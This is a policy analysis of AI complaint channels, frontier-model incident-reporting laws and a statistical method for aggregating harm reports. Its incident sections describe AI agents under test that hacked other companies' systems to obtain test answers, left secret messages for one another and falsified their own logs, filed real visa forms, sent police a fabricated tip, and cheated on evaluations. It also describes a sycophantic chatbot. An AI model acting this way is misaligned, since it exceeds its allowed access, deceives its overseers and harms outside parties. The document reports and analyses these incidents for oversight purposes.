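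Two other channels cover general-purpose models themselves. Article 89(2) allows companies that build products on somebody else's model to complain about its provider. They must sign a form explaining why they qualify and what the provider did wrong, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). People with a professional connection to a provider can report it anonymously through a secure inbox, described in the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. This group includes employees, contractors, shareholders and board members, according to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026).

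| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National authority | Anyone | Most AI systems | Depends on the country |
| AI Office complaints tool | Anyone | Systems that only the AI Office supervises | No |
| Article 89(2) | Companies building on a model | Duties of the model's provider | No |
| Whistleblower tool | People professionally connected to a provider | Models, and systems that only the AI Office supervises | Yes |

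A company that complains under Article 89(2) would be accusing a supplier it depends on, so it has good reason to hesitate. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that the Commission keeps complaint files for ten years after closing them, and that the accused provider can see the file when defending itself. A start-up that fears losing access to a model may prefer to let a larger competitor complain.

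Complainants who use the AI Office's form may face a similar risk. Rijo's *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (2026) reports that draft rules published in October 2026 would let the accused company access the file only through outside advisers. Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports the draft but asks for stronger protection for third parties who supply information.

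Insiders are safer now than when the whistleblower tool opened at the end of November 2025. At that point, the Act's protection against retaliation was still about eight months away, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*.

### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a woman in Spain applies for 40 jobs through the same recruitment software and hears back from none of them. She suspects that it marks down people who have taken parental leave. In December 2026 she could complain under the Act that the software analysed her emotions in a video interview, because the Commission's guidelines treat recruitment as part of the workplace. She could not yet complain that the software's makers had failed to check their data for bias.

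From December 2027, a job applicant in the EU should be in a much better position than one in New York. Employers will have to tell applicants when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, and authorities will be able to demand the maker's documents, data and source code. Applicants will also be able to look up the system in an EU database.

Some makers will argue that their hiring tool poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt. They must still register it, so their claim will leave a public record, unlike an employer's decision that Local Law 144 does not apply. But the European Parliament and Council dropped the requirement to publish a short summary of the reasons. A complainant will be able to see which exemption the maker has claimed, but only an authority can ask for the full assessment.

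Where a rejected job applicant should complain about hiring software depends on who made it. If a specialist company built it on another firm's model, the national authority is responsible. If the software is part of LinkedIn, the AI Office supervises LinkedIn, but the national authority still supervises a separate employer that uses it. An applicant who doesn't know whether the software or the employer caused her rejection may need to complain to both the AI Office and the national authority.

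The AI Office's form doesn't make it much easier to work out where to complain. PPC Land found that the form lists fewer exceptions than the law does, so some people will probably send their complaints to the wrong place. The AI Office can forward a complaint if the person who made it agrees, which is better than what New York's hotline did in most of the Comptroller's test calls.

Data-protection law may help her sooner. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself count as a solely automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a hiring score, even if a recruiter formally makes the final choice.

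### A chatbot user

Suppose a man spends an hour discussing a refund with "Anna" on a shop's website and later learns that Anna was software. If nothing made this clear, he can already complain. The complaint goes to the national authority if the shop's supplier built the chatbot on someone else's model, and to the AI Office if the model's developer also made the chatbot. A saved copy of the whole conversation would be good evidence, because the alleged breach is the missing notice.

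He would have more trouble if Anna had admitted to being a chatbot but invented a refund policy. The AI Act has no general rule that chatbots must be accurate, so he would probably have to rely on consumer law. If a chatbot invents facts about a real person, data-protection law may apply, because it requires personal data to be accurate. The Austrian privacy group noyb made that argument in 2025 on behalf of a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a child murderer.

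### A citizen worried about a frontier model

Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. A retired engineer might read a company's safety report, notice that it describes no tests of a newly released model, and suspect that the company skipped them.

National authorities do not supervise these models, and the AI Office's complaints form excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which set out model providers' duties. She can't use Article 89(2) because she has no product built on the model, and she can't use the whistleblower tool because she has never worked for the company. The Act therefore gives her no formal way to complain about what may be the most serious breach in these three examples.

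She could argue that the form is narrower than the law. Mishcon de Reya's *Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority* reproduces Article 85, which covers infringements of "the provisions of this Regulation" without excluding any. The Commission would probably answer that Article 85 concerns market surveillance authorities, and that the AI Office acts as one for AI systems but not for models. That reading fits the structure of the Act, but it is hard to see why the public should have more rights over a chatbot's missing label than over a missing safety test.

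The engineer could still write to the AI Office, or to its scientific panel, a group of independent experts who can formally alert the office to risks from a model. A campaign group might try to qualify under Article 89(2) by releasing a simple app built on the model, much as American groups gain standing to sue over a river through a member who uses it. The Commission might reject this as a trick. Approved consumer organisations can also bring collective court cases over breaches of the Act, but they would have to show a threat to consumers' interests.

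The AI Office doesn't need a complaint to act. It sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). But the office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so it could benefit from careful outside readers.

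### Countries without an authority

The right to complain is of little use without an authority to receive complaints, and EU countries were supposed to appoint theirs by August 2025. An early version of the European Commission's public list named contact points for only eight of the 27 countries, and three of those were provisional. The list has probably grown since, but some countries were still not ready when the transparency rules took effect in August 2026.

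Denmark was one of them. Its government's bill to set up supervision lapsed when the country held an election in March 2026. Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, said that citizens who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain (B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026)). The business group Dansk Industri was also unhappy that companies had to follow the rules at once but had no authority they could ask for guidance.

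The Commission's pages on its three channels do not give the number of complaints or reports received. Publishing the totals, with the number that led to an information request or investigation, would take little work and not identify anyone. It would also show early on whether the EU was receiving as few complaints as New York, which received two in two years.

### When the regulator does nothing

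Under Article 85, authorities must ensure that complaints are "taken into account" in market surveillance and must have a procedure for handling them. The Act sets no deadline for a reply and gives complainants no right to a decision or to sue an authority that ignores them, although national law may set a deadline or grant these rights.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is much stricter. An authority must investigate a complaint to an appropriate extent. If it fails to handle the complaint, or does not report on progress or the outcome within three months, the complainant can take the authority to court. The privacy group noyb did this in Sweden after complaining about Spotify in January 2019. A Stockholm court ruled in noyb's favour in 2022, and in June 2023 the regulator fined Spotify 58 million kronor, about €5 million.

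Complainants can challenge a regulator's refusal to act as well as its failure to respond. In a second ruling of December 2023, about a German credit agency that kept old insolvency records, the EU Court held that national courts must be able to review a regulator's decision on a GDPR complaint in full, including whether it was right about the facts and the law. The Court rejected the idea that such a complaint is merely a petition.

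The Court has also limited this right. In September 2024 it considered a complaint against a German savings bank whose employee had repeatedly looked at a customer's data without permission. The bank had disciplined her, and the regulator took no further action. The Court held that a regulator that finds a breach need not impose a fine or other measure if none is necessary to put things right, so a complainant can insist on a proper examination but cannot demand a punishment.

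The AI Act lets more people complain than the GDPR does, but gives them weaker rights. A GDPR complaint must normally concern the complainant's own data, whereas anyone can report a breach of the AI Act. The Act's preamble justifies Article 85 partly on the grounds that people harmed by AI already have remedies under other laws. This is true of the job applicant, who can use discrimination and privacy law, but it doesn't help the retired engineer, because a skipped safety test may not have harmed any identifiable person yet.

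National authorities get better treatment from the AI Office than citizens do. If an authority sends a reasoned request about a system the office supervises, the office must say within four months whether it will act, and give its reasons if it won't. A campaign group with strong evidence might therefore do well to persuade a national authority to make the request. A person whom the AI Office ignores can complain to the European Ombudsman, whose recommendations are not binding.

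Strong rights against a regulator may not be enough to change a company's behaviour. In May 2021 noyb and three other groups complained to regulators in five countries about Clearview AI, an American company that had scraped billions of photos to build a face-search engine. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and France added €5.2 million the next year because Clearview had not complied with the French regulator's order. In noyb's case, the Austrian authority took two years to find that Clearview had broken the law. It told the company to delete the complainant's data but imposed no fine.

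In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, saying that the company had ignored EU authorities' decisions. Clearview had no office in the EU and little to lose there. A fine would be much easier to collect from the biggest AI companies, which have European offices and millions of paying customers.

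## Incident reporting for the most capable AI models

The public can use the EU's online complaints tool, but it does not cover the safety duties of companies that develop frontier models. Since January 2026, California has let anyone report a serious incident involving such a model, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Both states still depend mainly on developers to report their own incidents. The first big test came in July 2026, when it emerged that agents OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. California officials said the breach fell below the state's reporting threshold.

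### Who has to report, and how fast

California's law, SB 53, requires less of developers than SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits of the leading AI companies. An early version of SB 53 also required independent audits, starting in 2030, but legislators dropped them to meet objections, according to a California Assembly analysis (2025). Without auditors, the state relies heavily on developers' reports about themselves.

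SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, according to the copy of the law on Counsel Stack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act has the same 24-hour rule but otherwise allows only 72 hours (New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026)). A similar law in Illinois also takes effect in January 2027.

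In the EU, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | "Without undue delay" |
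| Who receives reports | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Who else can report | Anyone | Anyone | People connected to the provider, and companies building on its model |
| What officials must publish | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | No yearly summary required |

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes California's existing online portal, where the public and developers can report incidents. A report must give the date, describe the incident, explain why it qualifies, and state whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model. Outsiders will often not know the last two. Officials in both states must review reports from developers but only "may review" those from the public. Both states also exempt individual reports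 from their public-records laws.

New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but only from developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The first penalty is therefore at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The bill text published by the New York State Senate rules out private lawsuits over violations, so someone whose report leads to no action cannot sue the developer, whereas river users can sue polluters under the Clean Water Act.

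### What counts as a critical safety incident

California, New York and Illinois define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena, two legal researchers, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). It covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or injury.
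- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The laws define such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This does not count if it happens during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

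Only the last kind can include a near miss, which *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines as an event that could have caused harm but did not. Aviation regulators collect near misses because they reveal dangers before anyone dies. The state laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred, when the authorities would probably have heard about it anyway.

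The EU's somewhat broader definition covers death and injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringements of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property. The Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026).

### How the Hugging Face breach came to light

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own and had gone looking for the answers to an internal test of their hacking ability.

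At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. His office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that lawmakers had not intended SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. In the reported statements, neither Snow nor his office said which part of the definition the breach failed to meet.

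Nobody was hurt, so only the deception category could apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide anything from OpenAI. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated with OpenAI's permission and published their findings in late August, after Snow testified. They found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and falsified parts of their own activity logs, which makes it much easier to argue that the deception category applies.

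The law excludes deception during an evaluation only if the evaluation was designed to elicit that deception. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so the exclusion may not cover this incident, although KQED reports that the law excludes this kind of test.

California's best argument is that the breach did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Stealing test answers is far less serious than killing 50 people, although agents that can break into one company without instructions might do worse elsewhere. The state's conclusion is therefore defensible, but Arnold and Llerena object that officials would often need the details of an incident to judge whether it meets the threshold, and reports are meant to provide those details.

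A mandatory report might have told the public almost nothing, because the law requires little more than a date and a short description, and officials would have kept both confidential. OpenAI's voluntary disclosure was far more useful because outside experts could question it. But OpenAI limited the outside investigation. METR and Redwood could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. California's attorney general has announced a separate investigation.

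### What OpenAI told the EU

On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before these became public, according to Reuters (Foo, 2026). Anthropic had announced the previous day that Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during tests. For OpenAI, the officials presumably meant before the company's own announcement, since Hugging Face had already published its account.

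The AI Office found the documents that the two companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, quotes the Commission's Henna Virkkunen as saying the requests concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring. The AI Office asked OpenAI about a breach that California did not require the company to report.

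It is still unclear whether EU law required OpenAI to report the breach. The damage may not have been serious enough, and the Act might not cover a model that a company is only testing internally. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, replied that this did not give enough legal certainty.

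OpenAI has not formally reported every incident. It filed an EU report after its agents hijacked a German wiki, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* classes the hijacking as an incident without damage. But when Euractiv asked the Commission about another incident, known as "RubyGems", OpenAI had not filed a report on it, according to *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. When the reporting threshold is this vague, the company first decides what to report.

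### Twenty visa applications

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its agents had submitted 20 US visa applications through the State Department's real website during testing. They filed one in May and 19 in August, and the government had processed none of them when Anthropic found them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The agents submitted the incomplete forms after practice environments failed to load (Cross, 2026, *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*).

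In the same round of disclosures, Anthropic said that a model had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The tip had no contact details and was marked as spam. Anthropic found it only in late September, while rechecking old test results, and the police called the delay unacceptable (Izvestia Ukraine, *Під час випробувань ШІ Claude Haiku самовільно подав 20 фейкових заявок*). Anthropic has since stopped giving models live web access in internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

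These incidents did far less harm than the Hugging Face breach, but they were harder to see from outside. Hugging Face noticed thousands of automated actions within hours and correctly suspected an AI agent, though it could not tell whose. The State Department receives millions of visa applications a year and had no obvious reason to suspect that software had written 20 incomplete ones. The police could see that a tip was useless, but not that it came from an AI company's test. People outside these organisations could not have seen the incidents.

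The state laws almost certainly would not have required a report. Izvestia Ukraine attributes both incidents to Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, which may not have used enough computing power to count as a frontier model. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving less powerful models.

The deadlines would not have helped either, because they generally start when a developer discovers an incident or has good reason to believe that one occurred. A company that does not read its logs can stay within the law for months. Anthropic's intrusions into other companies went back to April, but the company did not begin the review that found them until 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement (The Decoder).

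### What public databases can add

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit, established the AI Incident Database, which anyone can read and submit reports to. However, this and similar databases rely mainly on news and other published reports, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents and hazards from news articles. Neither the database nor the monitor can make a company answer questions, preserve evidence or fix anything.

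Incident databases also cover different events from the state laws. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) found that the AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports but covered only tangible harm from systems already in use and excluded near misses. These databases can show which kinds of failure keep making the news, and they include cheap systems that no frontier law covers. But they could not have recorded the visa applications before Anthropic disclosed them.

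Journalists sometimes get companies to disclose incidents when the law does not. After Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside lab, Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. Even a government can struggle to learn what happened to its own systems. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and it sent the notice to a general public inbox.

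### Insiders and the White House

Employees may be the best source of early warnings because outsiders can see so little. In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged AI workers and others with relevant information to use her office's whistleblower portal, which accepts anonymous reports (Laguerre (2026), in *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available*). An employee could report that a company ignored warning signs in May, even if no reportable incident followed until July.

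New York has also been preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. On 10 November it opened a portal where large developers must register by 1 January (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, Attorney General James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

No federal law clearly requires developers to report such incidents. In September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord committing them to four layers of controls and audits. After the visa disclosure, a White House task force created on 4 October told AI companies to disclose unauthorised agent behaviour immediately, and called this "not optional", according to Cross. Companies that want good relations with the government will probably take the demand seriously, but it is unclear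 what penalty they would face for ignoring it.

### Where to set the threshold

On 21 August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). California does not appear to have amended the law. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta still described the law's definition of an incident as narrow and wrote that no breakout had clearly met it.

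*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, goes further and recommends mandatory reporting of near misses, including those during training, evaluation and internal use. The table shows roughly what each rule would cover, though the details would depend on the final wording.

| | Hugging Face breach | Visa applications | Agent escapes a test but stays inside the company |
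|---|---|---|---|
| Current state laws | No, according to California officials | Almost certainly not | Only if it involves deception and a higher risk of catastrophe |
| OpenAI's proposal | Yes | Probably not, since anyone can fill in the form | Only if it could have breached someone else's security |
| GovAI's proposal | Yes | Probably | Probably |

The strongest argument for requiring companies to report near misses is that OpenAI noticed irregular activity about two months before Hugging Face announced the breach. A report in May might have led somebody to ask whether the tests should continue. A reporting requirement would have helped with the visa forms only if Anthropic had noticed the first application before its agents submitted the other 19.

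Too many reports could bury the important ones. METR had found earlier in the year that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, and under a careless definition, every attempt could count as a near miss. About 700 agents joined the attack in the OpenAI case, so the rules would also have to count this as one incident. America's car safety regulator received many complaints about General Motors' ignition switches and still missed the pattern.

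The cost of reading the reports is probably manageable. If developers filed a hypothetical 10,000 reports a year and an official spent an hour on each, reading them would take about six full-time staff. New York can charge large developers for the cost of its office. Hiring officials who understand the reports may be harder than funding their salaries.

Arnold and Llerena suggest reserving urgent deadlines for the most severe incidents and letting companies report the rest periodically. During an emergency, a company could send a brief notice and provide the details later. They also warn against making the duty to report depend on a company's own risk assessment unless the law sets minimum standards for that assessment. Otherwise, the company could avoid reporting by assessing risks less carefully.

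### Who investigates, and who is protected

GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The limits OpenAI placed on METR show why a company's invitation is not enough. Anthropic later gave METR broader access for eight weeks, with the option of more time. This included access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of Anthropic's own incidents (Anthropic). But Anthropic did so voluntarily, and a less cooperative company could refuse. A law requiring independent investigations would need to specify who chooses and pays the investigator, or it could recreate the conflict of interest that corrupted Gujarat's pollution audits.

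Another recommendation is more reliable "agent attribution", the ability to trace an agent's actions to whoever is running it. This would have helped Hugging Face, the State Department and the Philadelphia police more than any reporting form. One way to do it would be to attach an identifier to an agent's web traffic, but an agent that has escaped its restrictions might also remove the identifier. Developers would still need to keep good records, and GovAI wants the law to specify which ones.

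Companies worry that a frank report will expose trade secrets or help someone sue them. Keeping reports confidential addresses some of these worries but leaves the public uninformed. GovAI also proposes piloting a safe harbour, which would give companies some legal protection for reporting early and candidly. This could let a company escape responsibility by confessing, but a narrow version could reduce regulatory penalties for prompt reporting while leaving victims free to claim compensation.

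### Reports from everyone who deploys a model

Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers, and the company may be unable to report incidents there because it never learns of them. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a proposal from Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, Matias and Zhang (2026) therefore want reports from the whole deployment chain, which could include the business that turns a model into an agent and the hospital that uses it.

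Matias and Zhang also argue that a threshold based on computing power is a poor guide to the risks of agents. A small model that can send emails and make payments may do more damage than a larger one that only answers questions. They would consider how independently a system acts, where it operates and which tools it can use.

This would fill a gap, but it would also cover thousands of organisations with no safety staff. A dentist whose booking agent sends the wrong appointments should not have to file the same report as OpenAI. Several companies in the chain might report the same failure, or each might assume another had done so. Matias and Zhang call for common standards and cheaper ways to report, which would reduce the burden. A sensible first step would be to require reports only from businesses that give agents access to money, medical records or other organisations' systems, and let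 everyone else report voluntarily.

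## When many reports amount to evidence

If one dentist reports that an AI booking agent sends out the wrong appointments, the dentist may have set it up badly. If 200 dentists report the same thing, the agent is probably at fault. But a regulator would also want to know whether 300 dentists use it or 300,000, and whether something prompted the unhappy ones to complain.

### How users caught a flattering chatbot

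In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to VentureBeat (2025), the update had made the model flatter users and praise virtually any idea. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

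OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured flattery, and OpenAI went with the users' opinion.

User feedback may also have contributed to the problem. OpenAI had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had limited flattery. A thumbs-up shows only that somebody liked an answer, and a man may like an answer that praises his decision to stop taking his medication. A reporting scheme therefore has to collect information about harm as well as satisfaction.

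The complaints on social media worked better, partly because likes and reposts on X showed roughly how many people had noticed the same fault. Dai and colleagues contrast this with Reddit posts from about the same time, which described people developing "spiritual delusions" over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. Those stories reached national magazines but brought no such quick response. One reason was that the problem was harder to fix, since OpenAI could not simply undo one update. Dai and colleagues suspect another reason was that Reddit posts and magazine features are individual stories, which are weaker evidence of a pattern.

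Social media can still reveal trends. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, which found that posts about using the chatbot for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Someone watching the forum could have spotted the growth almost as it happened, but couldn't have worked out how common such use was, because Reddit posters are not a random sample of ChatGPT's users.

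### Pooling reports about one system

Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting to catch faults that don't go viral. For example, a hospital running such a system might pool its doctors' comments on note-writing software and discover that the software makes mistakes with medicines that patients must take on a schedule. The hospital could then warn its doctors and the supplier.

Many existing schemes collect reports without acting on the patterns in them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. This may help the person who complained. Academics have found worrying trends in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement action or new law that had come from the complaints as a whole. By contrast, officials who run VAERS, the American database of suspected vaccine side effects, look for problems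 that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, and then investigate.

It also matters who runs the scheme. A developer knows when it changed its product and can fix a fault directly, but it can also ignore the results or keep them secret. An outside group can publish the results but cannot make the company respond. In 2020 and 2021, the non-profit Mozilla used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible, especially for people who didn't speak English. YouTube commented publicly on the study but never said whether it had changed anything in response.

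### A test that can run after every report

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test to find groups that a system harms unusually often. The test compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the system's users. If women over 65 make up 10% of a bank's loan applicants but file 20% of the complaints, the difference needs an explanation. An administrator therefore has to know who uses the system as well as who complains about it.

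Reports arrive one at a time, and people want to check them as they come in. But an ordinary significance test allows some chance of a false alarm, for example 5%, each time someone runs it. Anyone who reruns it after every new report will eventually get a false alarm from a random streak.

One of the paper's two solutions keeps a score that rises or falls with each report, like a gambler's winnings after each bet. In a simplified version, a group makes up 10% of users, and the test is designed to detect whether it makes up 20% of reports. The score starts at 1. A report from the group is twice as likely if the group's true share of reports is 20% as if it is 10%, so each one multiplies the score by 2. Every other report multiplies it by 0.89 (80% divided by 90%). The alarm sounds when the score reaches 20.

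If the group really sends in only 10% of the reports, this is a fair game, because the average multiplier is 1:

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.89 ≈ 1

A gambler who starts a fair game with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching $20, however long he plays. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, even if the administrator checks after every report for years. If the group's true share is 20%, the evidence typically grows by about 4.5% per report and reaches 20 after roughly 70 reports.

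The 5% limit applies to false alarms that arise by chance, not to those caused by false reports. Five false reports in a row at the start would raise the evidence from 1 to 32 and set off the alarm, so a few people working together could do this in an afternoon. After 50 reports in the normal proportions, the evidence would have fallen to about 0.16, and a false alarm would take seven false reports in a row, which is still little obstacle to the crowds that already flood review sites with bad ratings.

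In the full test, an administrator can require a group's share of reports to exceed β (beta) times its share of users, where β is a number the administrator chooses. In the simple example, an alarm shows only that the group's share of reports is above 10%. With β set to 2, it would show that the share is above 20%. The full test also adjusts the size of each bet as reports come in.

An administrator who doesn't know which group to worry about can test many at once, but must set a higher threshold for each. With 29 groups, the alarm threshold in the example would rise from 20 to 580. Because the evidence grows by multiplication, the number of reports needed only about doubles, from 70 to 140. Small groups are a bigger difficulty. A group that made up 1% of users and 2% of reports would need more than 750 reports to set off the original alarm, so the test is slowest for the small minorities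 whose problems are also least likely to go viral.

### When some groups complain more

A group can be overrepresented in the reports because the system harms its members more or because they are more likely to report harm. The table applies the simple test to a group that makes up 10% of users.

| The group, compared with other users | Its share of reports | Typical number of reports before an alarm |
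|---|---|---|
| Harmed equally, equally likely to report | 10% | Probably no alarm |
| Harmed twice as often, equally likely to report | 18% | About 100 |
| Harmed equally, twice as likely to report | 18% | About 100 |
| Harmed twice as often, half as likely to report | 10% | Probably no alarm |

The second and third groups look identical in the data, although the system treats only one of them worse. The system treats the fourth group badly, but the test will probably never detect it. Collecting more reports would not help in either case.

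Dai and colleagues deal with this by making the assumption about reporting explicit. Suppose that no group files more than *b* times as many reports per harmed person as the average. If a group's share of reports is at least β times its share of users, then its true rate of harm, compared with the average, is at least:

β ÷ *b*

For example, if no group over-reports by more than 25%, *b* is 1.25. A group with 1.75 times its expected share of reports must then suffer harm at least 1.4 times as often as average (1.75 ÷ 1.25). For the third group in the table, *b* and the ratio of its share of reports to its share of users are both about 1.8. Dividing that ratio by *b* gives about 1, so the reports are no evidence of extra harm.

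Nobody can learn *b* from the reports alone. Complaints about pollution in China varied with income and internet access, and complaints about AI could easily vary in similar ways. An administrator can choose a cautious value of *b*, but the test will then miss more groups that are being harmed.

### How the test did on real data

The researchers first replayed VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and allowed a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. They set β to 2, which assumes that unharmed people in any group would report at no more than twice the average rate.

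The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. With β set to 3, it would have flagged the young men only 13 days later, after 80 reports. Later studies, which used more data, confirmed that young men were the worst-affected group.

This result is encouraging, but the researchers knew what they were looking for. They selected reports that mentioned myocarditis, and suggest that doctors' early case studies could have prompted somebody to do the same at the time. A system that watched hundreds of possible side effects would need stronger evidence before raising an alarm about any one of them. The speed of detection also depended on the order of the reports. When the researchers shuffled them 100 times, the betting test raised an alarm within 100 reports in only about 80 of the shuffles.

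The second experiment used data on American mortgage applications from 2019, in which journalists at The Markup had found large racial disparities. The researchers took about 183,000 rejected applicants at three of the largest lenders and divided them into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted a rejection as harm if the applicant's debts were low compared with their income. No complaints existed, so the researchers simulated them in three ways. In the first, 90% of the rejected applicants with healthy finances complained, but only 10% of those in the worst financial position did. In the second, everyone complained. In the third, the applicants in the worst financial position were the most likely to complain.

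| Who complained | Average reports before the first alarm, β = 1.2 | Average reports before the first alarm, β = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | About 16,400 |
| Everyone who was rejected | 519 | About 10,000 |
| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 403 | About 4,600 |

The groups that the betting test flagged first had actually suffered harmful rejections 1.65 to 1.98 times as often as average, even when most of the complaints came from people with poor finances. But the test raised an alarm sooner when the complaints were less reliable, so a quick alarm is not a sign of strong evidence. Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 made the test at least 11 times slower. The researchers suggest starting with a low β and raising it as reports come in, which is statistically valid with this kind of test.

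A faster test, which counts each group's reports and uses an approximate threshold, could be badly wrong. With β at 1.6 and complaints mostly from people with poor finances, it stopped after 271 reports on average, but the groups it flagged had been harmed only 1.05 times as often as average, so an investigator would have found almost nothing.

Even the complaints in the third set were more honest than those a real scheme would likely receive, since everyone who complained had at least been refused a loan, and nobody invented an application or complained many times. The experiment also could not show that the lenders had discriminated illegally, because they may have had other reasons for refusing people, such as a poor credit history.

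### What an alarm justifies

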